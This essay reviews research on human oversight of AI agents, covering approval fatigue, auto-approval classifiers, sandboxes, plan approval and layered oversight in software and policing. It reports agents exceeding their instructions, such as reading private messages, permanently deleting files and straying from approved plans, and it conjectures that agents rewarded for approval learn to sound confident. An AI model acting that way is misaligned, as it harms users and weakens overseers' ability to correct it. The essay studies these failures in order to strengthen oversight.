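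Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Those who had answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands auto mode blocked, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the commands were plainly dangerous, and 13.6% leaves a lot of room for error. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

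People did much better in Yan's experiment, although none of them had a professional software background. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions by an assistant during a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group blocked 59.6% of these. Most allowed the mildest, a phone call to confirm a flight. About a third let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

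The difference between 13.6% and 59.6% is probably due partly to how the requests were designed. Yan's participants read only 18 plain-language descriptions and had no other work to finish, while programmers often see a single line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information, for example by showing a short command but not the contents of the script it would run. Because the analysis covers only reports of trouble, it can't show how often approval works.

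### How programmers supervise agents

Programmers who do not read every request may be checking in other ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the interviewers also worked. The developers set limits on the agent beforehand, worked out a plan with it, and reviewed the code afterwards, but rarely watched it work. This is close to what Sheridan called supervisory control. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), another study of developers and their agents, starts from his framework.

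Some developers took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They judged it by its plan, as if the agent always did what the plan said, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed. Developers tended to trust the agent on subjects they knew little about. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask how the code worked. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and concerned fairly small tasks, so watching an agent at work may matter more now that agents run for longer.

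*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of 203 developers, suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully do not take the same care when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all the developers said they kept or audited a log of the agent's actions. Even a perfect code review could miss a command that exposes a password, because the command may leave no trace in the finished code.

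Knowing about the risks did not make people more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. All of this is self-reported.

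*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Software that learned its user's preferences from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's approval as lasting permission.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face, writing with Samir Passi, go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI wears down the attention and skill that people need to supervise it. Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial plants in 1983. The new version has several links, and the evidence for them is uneven:

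| Link in the argument | Main evidence | Strength for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Answering many requests wears down attention | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Fairly good |
| People who rely on automation lose skill and think less critically | Long experience with older automation, and early studies of AI users, including one of brain activity during essay writing | Suggestive |
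| People who have lost skill supervise agents badly | Developers' accounts of their shortcuts and of feeling distant from code they did not write | Plausible, but weak |
| Careless approvals then train agents to produce work that is easy to approve | Reasoning from how companies train models on people's responses | Conjecture |

Tiredness and lost skill are different problems, though the slogan treats them as one. A tired reviewer recovers overnight. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, so it isn't evidence about skill. Much of the evidence on skill concerns people who let AI do their work. Overseeing AI might have a different effect, and a programmer who reads every line an agent writes could even learn from it.

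Some evidence also suggests that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned when to step in, or they may have had more to interrupt because they let the agent run for longer.

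Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adjust to agents as they adjusted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions. That difference is real, but it does not show that people can't learn the new task. Their reply to the objection that better displays will solve the problem is more convincing. They argue that no display cures fatigue and that some may create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), by Hossain and colleagues, reports that a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them too sure of themselves.

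If a company rewards an agent for getting approval, and its users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent will learn to sound confident. This is a conjecture without direct evidence, but it is worth taking seriously. The company could detect the problem by comparing users' approvals with a careful check of the same work.

### Saving labour or keeping judgement

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes a difficulty in policing that even an alert and skilled reviewer faces. It contrasts narrow AI, built for one task, with general-purpose AI, such as a language model that will attempt anything a user can describe. A narrow system might report that two faces match. The officer doesn't repeat the comparison, but adds information the system lacks, such as the fact that the suspect was in hospital that day, so the review is useful and the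 system still saves work.

A language model that summarises a case file does analytical work that the officer would otherwise do. To check the summary, the officer must already know what a correct one would contain or read the file and work it out, so the officer can save much time only by not really checking. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot have both the full saving and full human judgement over the same work, and they call a policy that promises both "incoherent".

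The argument is strongest for omissions. If a summary leaves out a threat recorded on page 40, the officer will find out only by reading page 40. Checking for false statements can take much less time than writing the summary, so a force can still save some time. For example, an officer can correct a wrong date in seconds if the summary cites the page.

An obvious reply is to check only some of the work. Suppose a force needs 1,000 case summaries, and an officer takes an hour to write each one. An AI system drafts them almost instantly, but 50 of the drafts contain a serious error. Properly checking a draft takes 50 minutes and always finds the error if there is one.

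| Invented policy | Hours of checking | Hours saved | Serious errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every draft | 833 | 167 | 0 |
| Check 100 at random | 83 | 917 | 45 |
| Check the 100 that look riskiest, which contain 30 of the errors | 83 | 917 | 20 |
| Check none | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |

Relins and Birks are right that no row combines the full saving with no errors. But a force that can pick out the risky drafts keeps over 90% of the saving and removes more than half of the errors, which is a coherent policy if the force admits how many errors it is accepting. Checking a random sample removes few errors, but it lets the force estimate the error rate. If five drafts in a sample of 100 are seriously wrong, the rate across all drafts is probably between 2% and 11%, and the force can decide whether that is tolerable.

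Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can pick out the risky cases, because the stakes depend on who reads a document later. A summary of a minor incident looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. A police force could require the supervisor to read the original report before any such decision, but if the summary omits the worrying detail, the supervisor may never realise there is a decision to make. Random checks would catch a few of these cases, so they are worth doing even if the force also checks the cases that look serious.

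In Yan's experiment, 44 of the participants had selective review, in which a model chose which of the assistant's actions they would see. It showed them 10 of the 18 actions in the scripted day, including all seven that went too far. This saved effort, but the participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the 59.6% among people who had to judge every action. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, however, which is too short for fatigue to build up, so the experiment could not test whether selective review relieves it, the main benefit it promises.

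Some engineers already review an agent's steps selectively. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one who lets the agent run by itself on his own code but reviews each step when its work affects other teams. Commands and code are easier to sort by risk than police summaries, because the danger is more often visible in the command or code itself.

Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers can measure how it behaves in particular police tasks. They also prefer a narrow tool wherever one would do the job. A force could start by comparing AI summaries with the full files on closed cases, where nobody's safety depends on the result.

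### Which repairs have evidence behind them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list many ways to support overseers. Software could make users record their own view before they see the agent's, or gather related actions so that they can review them together. Employers could plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice, enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. The three call for research to evaluate these measures, and note that users may dislike software that stops them from relying on it too much. Other researchers and companies have tested some of the alternatives:

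| Repair | Evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link each request to the earlier steps that matter | Hossain's 80 volunteers | Better than a plain request, but no clear gain over a full log |
| Let users set standing rules in advance | Yan's 113 participants | Blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action |
| Have a second program check each action | Anthropic's 1,053 testers | Caught far more dangerous commands than people did |
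| Confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off area where it can do little harm | Anthropic's count of requests | 84% fewer requests |
| Have people decide before they see the AI's answer | Experiments on bail and loan decisions | A small gain, on single decisions |
| Breaks, rotation and practice without AI | Mostly research on older automation | Plausible for agents, but not yet shown |

Surprisingly, standing rules did not help. Yan let 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, while people who had set no rules and judged every request approved 40%. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected. Yan assigned some of the rule-setting group later than the others, so the comparison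 is not perfectly random.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which reports the figure for sandboxes, points out that sandboxes work only if somebody has set them up correctly. It also describes products that have the user approve a whole plan instead of each step. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage with them, which makes this approach attractive. But approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it. A biologist could have approved "calculate the average speed of the flies" and still have received the speed of one fly.

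Passi and Singh would divide oversight between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should let users click on any part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Deployers should give overseers time, training and the authority to stop the agent or have it repeat the work. Before adopting a system, they should also secure audit rights, including access to its records after an incident and the right to bring in an independent reviewer. Without these rights, a hospital whose agent altered patient files might depend on the vendor's goodwill to find out what happened. These proposals are sensible, but Passi and Singh derive them from fieldwork and have not tested them.

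Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a more formal division of labour, which grew out of a research seminar in 2025. They separate three layers of oversight:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single results. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns over many cases. A developer notices that the system is getting worse and retrains it.
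- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to require retraining.

The scheme relieves the person who approves each step of some of the work, because other people look for faults that no single case reveals. In the laboratory, someone who compared many runs of the fly analysis might have noticed that the answers changed as the agent chose different flies. Gaube and colleagues also define effective oversight as oversight that reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is. They provide a framework and a template for describing who does what, but do not measure whether the layers reduce harm. The extra layers also need staff who have time to read the records, and only one in five of the developers in Wu's survey logged or audited what their agents did.
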